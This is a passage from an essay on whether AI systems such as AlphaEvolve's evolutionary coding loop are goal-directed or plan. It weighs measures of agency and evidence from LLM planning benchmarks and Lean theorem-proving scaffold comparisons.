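Nothing in this system predicts the result of a choice before making it. All of its goal-directedness comes from selection, so a system can have a high MEG without planning.

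Real proposers are much better than random. If the proposer finds the best packing half the time, its own MEG is 0.14, and a loop that draws eight times has an MEG of 1.36. Both are now goal-directed to some extent, but the loop is much more so.

MEG also depends on how difficult the task is. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. MEG was 37.8 nats when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was any of three squares. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming to succeed. Likewise, in the toy case, if two of the four packings are equally good, eight draws include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, but MEG is only 0.67.

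Measuring the model's MEG requires care in choosing what to count as its goal. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation has the highest possible MEG with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs. For AlphaEvolve's model, a better target is the score of the resulting packing. MacDermott and colleagues add that when a system takes instructions, the target should include the instruction. A model that makes large circles when asked for large ones and small circles when asked for small ones might look aimless if we measured only their size.

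Accidents like the rock in the pipe are also a problem for MEG. Suppose a program always prints the third packing, which happens to be the best. Its MEG is 1.39, higher than the loop's, although it never uses a score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and they suggest looking at changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do. This works in the toy case. If we choose the best packing at random before each run, the fixed program's MEG falls to 0, while that of the loop with eight draws stays at 0.95.

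### Six traits

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set a more demanding standard in 2020. Kenton and colleagues list his six criteria: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. They say these describe a much stronger kind of agency than the one they mean, and that each criterion leaves room for interpretation. All six come in degrees, so a system can have a great deal of one and none of another.

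The whole loop is strongest on flexibility, the ability to change approach when circumstances change. It switches from grids to irregular layouts, or from one search method to another, as soon as the new approach scores higher. Coherence, which means that all the parts work towards one plan, is more mixed. Every part serves a single score, but the islands in the archive deliberately preserve competing ideas. The loop only partly meets the criterion of consequentialism, the choice of actions by the value of their outcomes, because it compares outcomes that have already happened. It lacks self-awareness because it has no representation of itself. As for scale, it can run for days, but only the score affects its choices.

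The model may have some features of goal-directedness that the loop lacks. It can describe itself as a language model whose code someone will run, which is at least a verbal form of self-awareness. It may also plan within a call. But it keeps nothing between calls, so any coherence across the run must come from the archive.

The whole system does not necessarily have every trait on the two lists. If the model plans an edit, the plan ends with the reply and is not available to the search rule. For the system to plan on a large scale, predictions would have to guide the long-term search, but AlphaEvolve's search rule uses measured scores instead.

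### Who draws the boundary?

Anyone applying these tests must first decide what counts as the system. Abel and colleagues argue that every judgement about agency depends on this choice and several others, and that no fact about the system determines them. They define an agent as something that has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They call a set of choices about how to apply these four conditions a reference frame.

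The boundary between an agent and its environment can be ambiguous. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person feels their way with a stick, and we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the world. Similarly, in AlphaEvolve's search mode, the evolved search program could be a tool that the loop uses or a component of the loop. The source of an action is just as unclear, because the model writes the edit, but only because the scaffold called it.

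Whether a system counts as adaptive can also depend on how we describe it. We could equally call a frozen model fixed, because it assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies every time it receives the same prompt, or adaptive, because its replies change when the scores in the prompt change. Abel and colleagues say that we can describe nearly any system either way, depending on which changes in behaviour we count.

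The toy case shows how much MEG can depend on the frame, that is, on how we describe a system's options. Suppose we leave the systems unchanged but record only whether they picked the best packing, without distinguishing between the three bad ones. There are now two options instead of four, so a random choice would be the best packing half the time. The proposer picks it only a quarter of the time, and its MEG rises from 0 to 0.13 because its choices are now best predicted by assuming that it avoids the best packing. The MEG of the loop with eight draws falls from 0.95 to 0.37. A loop with two draws has an MEG of only 0.01, so it now looks less goal-directed than its own proposer.

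These measurements can still be useful even if they depend on a frame of reference. Speed does too, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on the speed. Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary, but they also suggest that we could select frames by how well they help us predict and explain. If that is possible, some frames are better than others. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof for later work. Kenton and colleagues already accept a version of frame dependence. In their procedure, leaving the real goal out of a causal model makes the goal's immediate causes look like the goal.

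Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, a full stomach, or to stop another mouse from getting it. The goal of AlphaEvolve's loop could likewise be a large sum of radii, a sum above 2.635, or a record, and the same run could fit all three. This is a good objection, but experiments can rule out some of the possibilities. For example, if the loop keeps improving after it passes 2.635, then passing 2.635 was not its goal.

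Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they argue that the definition would count any behaviour as optimal. This argument is less convincing, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system's MEG is always 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the maximum in such a case, so all behaviour is equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. That is true, but a MEG of 0 still means that the mouse's behaviour shows no goal-directedness towards the cheese.

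The objection about interaction is more serious. When two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. A fixed loop with one proposer mostly avoids this problem, but a system of many models would not.

It is unclear whether looking inside the system avoids these difficulties. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a classifier to recognise it, though they concede that the kind of classifier they used may also be to blame. The experiment is weak evidence against the method they criticise, because their classifiers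 read raw weights, while that method reads activations, the temporary values inside a network as it processes an input.

### What survives a change of frame

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, take the opposite view. They treat agency as a measurable property of a system, separate from its intelligence, and want regulators to set limits on it. They propose three dimensions:

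- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it can proceed without asking a person;
- goal persistence, or how steadily it pursues a goal past obstacles.

They would measure each dimension by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and turn it up or down by adding a pattern to those activations. Under their scheme, insurers could charge more for systems with high readings, and governments could forbid readings above a fixed limit. They have not yet tested any of this, and they say their three dimensions may not be sufficient.

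The proposal does not capture AlphaEvolve's persistence. The loop can keep optimizing one score through thousands of failed candidates without human input, but this depends on the archive, which a probe inside the model cannot read. A regulator who relied on the probe could certify the model as having little persistence even though the system around it was very persistent. If agency is a property of the system, as Boddy and Joseph say, then measuring it has to include the scaffold.

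The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state the assumptions behind them. They recommend running AI systems in realistic simulations and recording how the systems behave over time under different constraints. They think this would let researchers study persistence and the effects of interventions without deciding what the systems intend. Kenton and colleagues need the same kind of evidence, though they use it to identify agents.

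People who disagree about the word "agent" can still agree on how the system responds to interventions. If we replace the scoring function before a run, will the loop return a different kind of program? If we change which candidate is best, will the proposer follow that change without seeing any scores? If we tell the model that its edit will have no effect, will it still write what the prompt asks for? If we empty the archive halfway through, will the search continue from where it was or start again? The choice of what to change and what to record is still a frame, but once people have specified it, the result does not depend on their opinion.

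Two experiments on AlphaEvolve already have this form, and neither required anyone to decide who the agent is. Google DeepMind tested the system without evolution, and another experiment changed the hint in the search for Nikodym sets.

Applied to the fixed loop, the tests agree more about the whole than about the model:

| Test | Model during one call | Whole loop during one run |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | A goal helps to predict its replies, but so does the assumption that it continues text | A goal helps to predict its progress, but so does reading the code |
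| Causal definition | Open, because following the prompt is not enough | An agent aiming at the score, if the change comes before the run |
| MEG in the toy case | 0 for a random proposer, 0.14 for one that is right half the time | 0.95 and 1.36 with the same proposers and eight draws |
| Ngo's six criteria | May plan within a call, but has no coherence across calls | Flexible and partly coherent, but without self-awareness or large-scale goals |
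| Where the tests agree | It keeps no goal of its own from one call to the next | It adapts to raise the score, and none of the tests shows a goal beyond the score |

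## Does any part of the system plan?

In the toy case, a loop that kept the best of eight random draws was strongly goal-directed by one measure, although no part of it made predictions. In a real system, predictions could guide choices in more places: the search rule, the scoring function, the model during a call, and the people who set up the problem.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski separates two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can make many attempts, and the failed ones do not matter as long as the final result is good. A control process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes which turns are possible later. AlphaEvolve is a selection process in this sense.

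Selection can reach a distant result without any foresight. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten digits each, which gives ten billion combinations, and a program starts with every dial wrong. In each round it turns one random dial to a random new digit, and it keeps the change only if the number of correct dials rises. When k dials are still wrong, a change succeeds with probability (k/10) × (1/9), so the expected number of rounds is

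90 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 264.

The program never predicts the effect of a turn. It succeeds because the score measures partial progress. If the lock revealed only whether it was open, the program could do no better than try the combinations one by one, which would take five billion attempts on average.

Selection also has trouble when reaching a better candidate requires going through a worse one. A planner can accept a temporary loss for a later gain. Sander's loop keeps only improvements, so it can reach the better candidate only if a single change produces it. AlphaEvolve's archive keeps some weaker programs for variety, but no part of the system predicts that they will lead to better ones.

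A chess program does look ahead. For each possible move, it works through the opponent's replies and its own answers, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and plays the move with the best prospects. Demski describes this as a control process with selection inside it, because the program plays the real game only once but can try many imaginary continuations. AlphaEvolve would do the equivalent if its search rule relied on predictions of how well a candidate program's descendants would score ten rounds later, instead of on measured scores.

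Demski adds that an efficient search must contain some control, because every test uses resources and a well-chosen candidate makes many other tests unnecessary. In AlphaEvolve, the language model is responsible for choosing the next candidate well, so any predictions are most likely to be found there.

### What 121 runs show about the loop

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 recorded runs of four open-source systems that resemble AlphaEvolve: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The dataset, EvoTrace, covers six mathematical tasks, including circle packing, and ten problems from programming contests. Five language models wrote the edits. Each run lasted 100 cycles, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total.

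Most of these programs were not ancestors of their run's best program. The chain of parents from the best program back to the seed typically had about six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming ones. Some of the other programs may still have helped, since a scaffold can show the model a program as an example without making it a parent. Planners also explore dead ends, so failed attempts alone are weak evidence about whether a system has foresight.

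The runs also restored code that they had deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues found that in the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, an edit changed a program's cooling rate, which controls how quickly a search stops accepting bad changes, from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Within five cycles the old value was back, and later edits deleted it and restored it again.

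The main text describes the 30% as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes changes to comments or spacing and lines that differ only in their numbers, so the share of exactly repeated code is smaller. The repeats are also better evidence of poor memory than of poor foresight, because even an excellent planner could propose the same change twice without knowing what a program's ancestors had deleted. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest giving the model that information.

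The most common edits in these runs were less likely to raise the score than some rarer ones. A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and it assigned exactly the same labels as a human on about three-quarters of a 200-edit sample. Adjusting constants was the most common type. Replacing a core part of the algorithm was rarer, but the odds that such an edit would raise the score were about 1.55 times as high. This is a correlation, so a run with more of these replacements would not necessarily have done better.

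To find out whether breakthroughs depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and, for each one, sent the same prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but the median replay reached 0.76 of the original's score with a different program. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible. I think that is too strong, because the ratio compares total scores, not improvements over the parent program. If a parent scores 96 and its child scores 100, a replay that returns the parent unchanged gets 0.96. One of their examples has that ratio, and they label it "parent-revert".

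Their last experiment tested how much of the progress came from adjusting constants. They took programs from the middle of a run, had a language model pick out up to eight adjustable numbers in each, and tuned these with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the numbers and uses it to choose the next values to test. With only 24 tests per program, tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. In 15 cases, the researchers compared the tuned program with the run's final best score, and in 13 of them it equalled or beat that score. On one problem about placing points in a triangle, the run had ended at 0.521, while tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

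Bayesian optimisation predicts scores before measuring them, so it has a little of the foresight that the loops' search rules mostly lack. But it only adjusts numbers in a program that something else had to write. The result suggests that the loops found useful structures fairly early and then used many model calls for work that a simpler method does better.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 15 models and eight tasks. The models that did best in evolutionary search made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of the possible solutions. The novelty of a model's solutions did not predict its final result. We would expect small steps from a good starting point if long-range progress came from selection, though a model may still choose each step with some foresight.

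A loop that relies on measured scores also cannot predict where those scores will be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored 30 runs on the contest problems using the organisers' private tests. In nine of them, the private result got worse while the public score improved.

These findings are good evidence that long-range foresight contributed little to the runs in EvoTrace. They are weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve, which can run for thousands of cycles and has a search rule that outsiders cannot inspect. The five models are also older than the best current ones. A stronger model might repeat itself less, but it would still depend on the scaffold to know what happened in earlier cycles.

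### Foresight in the set-up

If the search rule contributed foresight, replacing it with a cruder rule should make the results much worse. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tried this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, using nine of the mathematical problems that Google DeepMind had given AlphaEvolve. One baseline sends the model the same prompt repeatedly and keeps the best program at the end. The other works in batches, and each new prompt includes a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores.

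Gideoni and colleagues compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, using models from the same family and a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. On the inequality about sums, where a lower peak is better, the batch method reached 1.519 and ShinkaEvolve 1.522. AlphaEvolve did better than both, at 1.505, but Gideoni and colleagues think it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the exact counts could easily change.

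Both baselines still select, because they keep the best of many programs. But they don't prioritize some programs over others during a run, and on these problems that made their results only slightly worse.

Changing the problem made more difference. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the comparison reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions and was easier to optimise. All three methods now reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly twenty times as large as the earlier one. Someone had to judge that the wider class was worth searching, and people did this planning before the loop started.

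### Can the model plan, or only guess?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves. They see a model as a huge, unreliable store of knowledge that is good at suggesting candidates. Their proposed LLM-Modulo framework combines the model with outside verifiers that check each candidate and send back criticism. The verifiers guarantee that any accepted plan is correct, but the system finds a good plan only if the model suggests one. Kambhampati and colleagues name FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, as a similar system.

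Their evidence came from models of the GPT-4 generation. Blocksworld, a standard test, involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 34% of these problems after seeing one example. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, its success rate fell to about 4%. They concluded that the model was probably recalling familiar plans. Adding a verifier raised performance on the ordinary version to 82% within 15 rounds of feedback.

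It is less obvious whether a system plans when one part guesses and another checks. I think such a system does plan in Blocksworld, because the verifier contains a model of what each action does. The verifier works through a proposed plan step by step and rejects it if an action is impossible or the blocks end up in the wrong place. The system therefore chooses actions by the effects the verifier predicts.

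AlphaEvolve has the same structure, but in circle packing the packing itself is the product, so there is nothing left to predict. If the scoring function were instead a simulator that predicted how a power grid would respond to a set of instructions, the same loop would select actions for their expected effects on the world. That would be consequentialist planning, even if the search rule never looked ahead. AlphaEvolve's mathematical loop therefore lacks planning partly because its task is mathematical, and the same scaffold may plan in other uses.

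Newer models can plan alone, contrary to the claim that language models cannot. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems in eight domains. Many were much harder than the earlier tests, and some Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools and received no feedback, and a separate program checked their answers. The researchers also tested a version of every problem with random strings in place of the names. They compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

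| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Selection by a scaffold cannot explain these results, because no scaffold tried several answers and kept the best. Memory does not explain them well either. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, but it still solved 134 problems in the four it did not recognise, compared with 141 when those domains had their ordinary names.

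Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system that takes a constant time to produce each word cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This argument is weaker for a model that can write tens of thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. Gemini wrote much more when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments).

Gemini's results varied by domain. It solved all 45 problems in Spanner and 44 of 45 in Childsnack, two domains where plans repeat similar sequences of actions. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks. A long plan of this kind requires keeping track of where things are, but little comparison of possible futures. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, looking ahead helps because a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Gemini solved only 15 of those 45 problems,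 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar divide in eleven smaller open models. They used 1,040 questions and a statistical method from educational testing to estimate how many separate abilities best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers, and found two. The first, working out whether an action is possible and what it would change, improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second, working out whether a goal can be reached and what must happen on every route to it, hardly improved. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other.

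Huang and colleagues also gave the models files to record visited positions and dead ends. Seven of the eight models that could use this set-up were no more accurate overall than with ordinary written reasoning. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters, so we can't tell from the study whether the same weakness limits models like Gemini 3.1 Pro.

I would therefore keep only part of Kambhampati and colleagues' position. The best models can plan within a single call, sometimes as successfully as specialised software. But Gemini still failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary problems, and outside verifiers remain useful because, as Kambhampati and colleagues argued, nothing in a model guarantees that its plan is valid.

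### Looking for plans inside the model

In EvoTrace, more than half of the text the models produced was reasoning, averaging roughly 2,300 tokens per call. That is plenty of room for a model to compare approaches before it writes an edit. But written reasoning may not match the computation that produces the answer, so some researchers look for plans in a model's activations.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts, so it could evidently handle a step that was useful only for what came later. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. They suggest that it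 had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

The researchers then trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to output all ten at once so that it could not build a route by extending its own earlier guesses. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time before the reasoning and less often afterwards. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the longer route harder.

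The decoder got five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, routes through a maze often continue in the same direction, so a decoder using only the goal's approximate position could also beat random guessing by a wide margin. Other decoders showed that the activations contain a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal. Arghal and colleagues argue that their decoder was not just solving the maze itself, because larger decoders did not consistently do better. This makes it less likely that the decoder was solving the maze, but does not rule it out.

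There is also little evidence that the model uses what the decoder reads. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze where the goal or the model was somewhere else, the model's choices changed only if the swap was made in every layer at once and at particular points in the text. Arghal and colleagues say that a causal link has yet to be established. They also cite several studies in which models settled on later parts of their output before writing what came in between. As evidence on whether models plan, I give more weight to Corrêa and colleagues' problems, because a model can solve them only by producing a sequence of actions that works.

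### What happens to a plan after the call

A plan that AlphaEvolve's model makes during a call can outlast the call only if the scaffold saves some trace of it. A comment in the code, such as a note to try hexagonal rows next, would be saved with the program. A model in a later call could also infer some of the earlier ideas from the code itself.

Some scaffolds save more than this. Sander's loop lists recent ideas and their results, and GEPA gives the model written lessons from earlier attempts. These records might help a plan continue, but Pelleriti and colleagues found repeated lines in all four systems they studied, including GEPA.

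Even if the scaffold saves a plan, the model may not be able to carry out the second step. Suppose the plan is to break up a good circle packing, accept a lower score for one round, and then rebuild it in a better arrangement. Sander's loop would discard the broken packing before the model could continue. AlphaEvolve might keep it, but a later call would receive it as a parent only if the search rule selected it. To carry out plans that last longer than one call, a model needs some control over what the scaffold saves and what it puts in the next prompt.

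## How much of the success comes from the scaffold and how much from the model?

If a scaffold can stop a model from carrying out a plan, the same model should do better in some scaffolds than in others. Researchers check this with a matched-model comparison, in which they run the same model in several scaffolds so that differences in the results come from the scaffold. In the reverse experiment, they keep the scaffold and change the model.

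Either experiment can mislead if one system spends more than the other. *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026) found that the share of problems a system solved rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. Allowing each system the same number of attempts doesn't fix this, because attempts vary so much in size. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gives the example of two theorem provers whose developers both report results for a single attempt. An attempt can include 16 revisions of a proof plan in one prover and 50 rounds of writing and checking in the other. *h1* therefore compares systems by what they spend on model calls.

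Most of the careful comparisons concern proofs in Lean. Lean checks every proof by the same rules, whichever scaffold produced it, so nobody has to judge which result is better.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its basic agent

AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs of open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a basic version and a full version, which both use Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs. The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" for any missing step, so a file can compile while its proof still has gaps. Such a file is called a proof sketch. The system succeeds when the file compiles without any "sorry" and a separate checker confirms that the theorem is unchanged.

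The basic version is a simple agent loop, a minimal scaffold in which the model edits the file, reads any errors Lean returns, and edits again until it succeeds or its budget runs out. If gaps remain at the end of a conversation, the model writes what it has learned as a comment in the file, and a new conversation starts from there. The comment lets a plan carry over from one conversation to the next. Many copies of the loop can run in parallel without sharing anything.

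The full version adds AlphaProof, an earlier system that Google DeepMind trained to prove olympiad-level theorems in Lean. The model can send AlphaProof particular gaps to fill, and it may return a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The full version also adds an evolutionary search based on AlphaEvolve's, in which ten copies of the prover draw on a shared archive of sketches.

This search needs a substitute for a score, because a proof is either complete or not. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, reads seven sketches at a time and ranks them by how clear, plausible and novel they are. The scaffold converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, and keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches as candidates. It then favours the sketch with the highest value of

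q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the search has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks among the 64. Suppose V is 100. A sketch with a rating of 0.9 that the search has picked nine times gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. A sketch with a rating of only 0.5 that the search has picked once gets 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, so the search goes back to the one it has hardly tried.

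Unlike AlphaEvolve's search rule, this one partly accounts for where a sketch could lead, because it uses the ratings. To rank unfinished sketches, the rating model has to estimate whether their gaps can be filled at all.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years, though a few of the others are variants of the catalogued problems. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

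Problem 125, one of the nine, matters for the comparisons. Let A be the whole numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and let B be the numbers with the same property in base 4. The problem is whether the sums of one number from A and one from B always make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers from 1 to N, once N is large. The system proved that they do not, using the fact that some powers of 3 are very close to powers of 4.

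### What happens without the extra machinery

After these runs, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the basic agent and two intermediate versions on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much as the full version on problems 125 and 138, but about half as much on the others.

The success rates on two of the hardest problems show how uneven the comparison is. Each figure comes from ten trials, and each trial had ten copies of the prover:

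| Version | Problem 125 | Problem 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 10% | 80% |
| Basic agent with AlphaProof | 20% | 80% |
| Basic agent with evolutionary search | 0% | 30% |
| Full version | 50% | 10% |

The basic agent also solved problem 125, but in only one trial in ten. It did better than the full version on problem 152, which is about Sidon sets. The full version had been rather lucky to solve that problem during the original run.

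The effects of the additions also depend on each other. On problem 125, adding AlphaProof alone raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, and adding evolutionary search alone lowered it to zero, but adding both raised it to 50%. Ten trials give only rough percentages, so the exact pattern might not recur if the experiment were repeated. But if it did, there would be no meaningful way to credit evolutionary search with a specific share of the 40-point gain.

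The choice of problems is biased, because the full version had already solved all nine. The test could show that the basic agent was able to repeat these successes, but not what it would have found among the other 344 problems. Given its results on problem 152, it might have solved some that the full version missed.

Changing the model had a much larger effect than simplifying the scaffold. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent with Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither model solved any of the nine problems in 100 attempts. Gemini 3.0 Flash also solved none when it could call AlphaProof, and AlphaProof solved none by itself.

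The scaffold came to matter less during the project. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they chose the full version because simple loops were performing poorly on competition problems when they planned the work. They attribute the basic agent's later success to better models and to feedback from Lean's compiler. They expect the full version's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve, so any estimate of how much a scaffold contributes is specific to the models available at the time.

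### Simple loops with newer models

The 492 OEIS conjectures allow another comparison of scaffolds. Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, gave them to general-purpose models in a simple agent loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that reports the remaining budget. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), GPT-5.5 resolved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22%. Nexus had proved 44 (9%). Both systems spent an average of about $10 on each conjecture they resolved.

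Both the scaffold and the model differ between the 44 and the 147 results. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Adamczewski did not run Gemini 3.1 Pro in his simple loop, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap is due to the loop.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also checked their results more strictly than Adamczewski did. They reviewed their 44 results to make sure that the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. Adamczewski used the statements as they were, and he thinks some are probably mistranslated. A mistranslated conjecture is often easier to settle than the real one. When he repeated the check with a different proof checker, his total fell from 147 to 144.

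Adamczewski's comparison with matched models is more informative. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, he replaced the simple loop with one that could delegate work to subagents, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. The models resolved no more conjectures than before. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers did not help either. This is good evidence that these additions were unnecessary, but none of them resembles Nexus's evolutionary search.

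### The same model in both scaffolds

Moalla and colleagues, most of them working at Meta, made the missing comparison. Their scaffold, h1, is another simple agent loop for Lean. A model edits a file, sees the compiler's output after every edit, and can search Lean's mathematical library or test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the proof. If the proof fails, another model call summarizes the conversation's verified progress, lessons and useful lemmas, and the model continues from its current file. The scaffold includes no instructions to split a theorem into parts or follow a particular search procedure.

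They ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the nine Erdős problems and compared it with the published results for Nexus:

| Measure | h1, one attempt | Full Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on five problems | 82.5% | 76% |
| Mean cost of a success on those five | $121 | $317 |
| Success rate on problem 125 | 0% | 50% |
| Average success rate on all six | 68.75% | 71.67% |

Moalla and colleagues' claim that h1 is both cheaper and more successful than full Nexus applies only to the first five problems. They left out problem 125 because all sixteen of h1's attempts failed, so its cost per success is undefined. This justifies excluding the problem from the cost comparison, but it also removes the problem on which Nexus's extra components helped most. Averaged over all six problems, Nexus's success rate is three percentage points higher, a difference too small to mean much with sixteen attempts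 per problem for h1 and ten for Nexus.

On cost, h1 has a clearer advantage, although the figures for both h1 and Nexus exclude some spending. Including failed searches raises h1's cost on the five problems from $121 to $138. Nexus's published costs exclude AlphaProof, which would add about $60 per problem.

h1's failure on problem 125 may not reflect a limit of simple loops. Every attempt ended because Lean took too long to check the file, so the obstacle may have been technical. Nexus's basic agent is also a simple loop, and it occasionally solved the problem.

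On easier problems, h1 has performed about as well as other elaborate scaffolds. Goedel-Architect plans lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best of its four runs solved 597 of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. One run of h1 with the same model solved 598, at an estimated $1.08 per problem, compared with $1.47 for Goedel-Architect.

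Moalla and colleagues found only two of 707 benchmark problems that an elaborate scaffold solved and h1 did not. But they allowed h1 repeated attempts on some problems and newer models on others, so this is not a full matched-model comparison.

### The bitter lesson

Moalla and colleagues see these results as an example of the "bitter lesson". The computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced the name in a 2019 essay, where he argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually do better than methods built around human knowledge of a subject. A scaffold that makes a model break every theorem into lemmas is built around a human idea of how to find a proof. A good enough model can do this without the scaffold when it suits the problem. The fixed procedure is then redundant, and it could hinder the model on problems that need a different approach.

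One piece of evidence for this argument is weaker than it looks. On 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, an elaborate scaffold called MerLean solved ten with Claude Opus 4.7, while h1 solved nine with the same model. When Moalla and colleagues gave h1 the next version of the model, it solved thirteen. They say the newer model closed the gap, but nobody ran MerLean with the newer model, and they concede that it would probably have improved too. The experiment shows that models are getting better at proofs, but not that the scaffold no longer matters.

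Their point about poor baselines is more convincing. Goedel-Architect's developers had compared it with their own simple loop, which solved 54.5% of a 200-problem subset with 32 attempts per problem. With the same model and one attempt per problem, h1 solves 89% of the full set. Comparing Goedel-Architect only with the weaker loop would overstate how much its planning contributed.

The evidence about search rules is similar. Gideoni and colleagues' crude baselines nearly matched an evolutionary system, and Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that none of 30 search strategies reliably beat a simple baseline.

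But the comparison with Goedel-Architect's baseline is also evidence that scaffolds matter. Both loops were simple and used the same model, yet one did far better than the other, so something in the scaffold must have made the difference, even if it was not an elaborate search procedure.

### Simple loops can differ greatly

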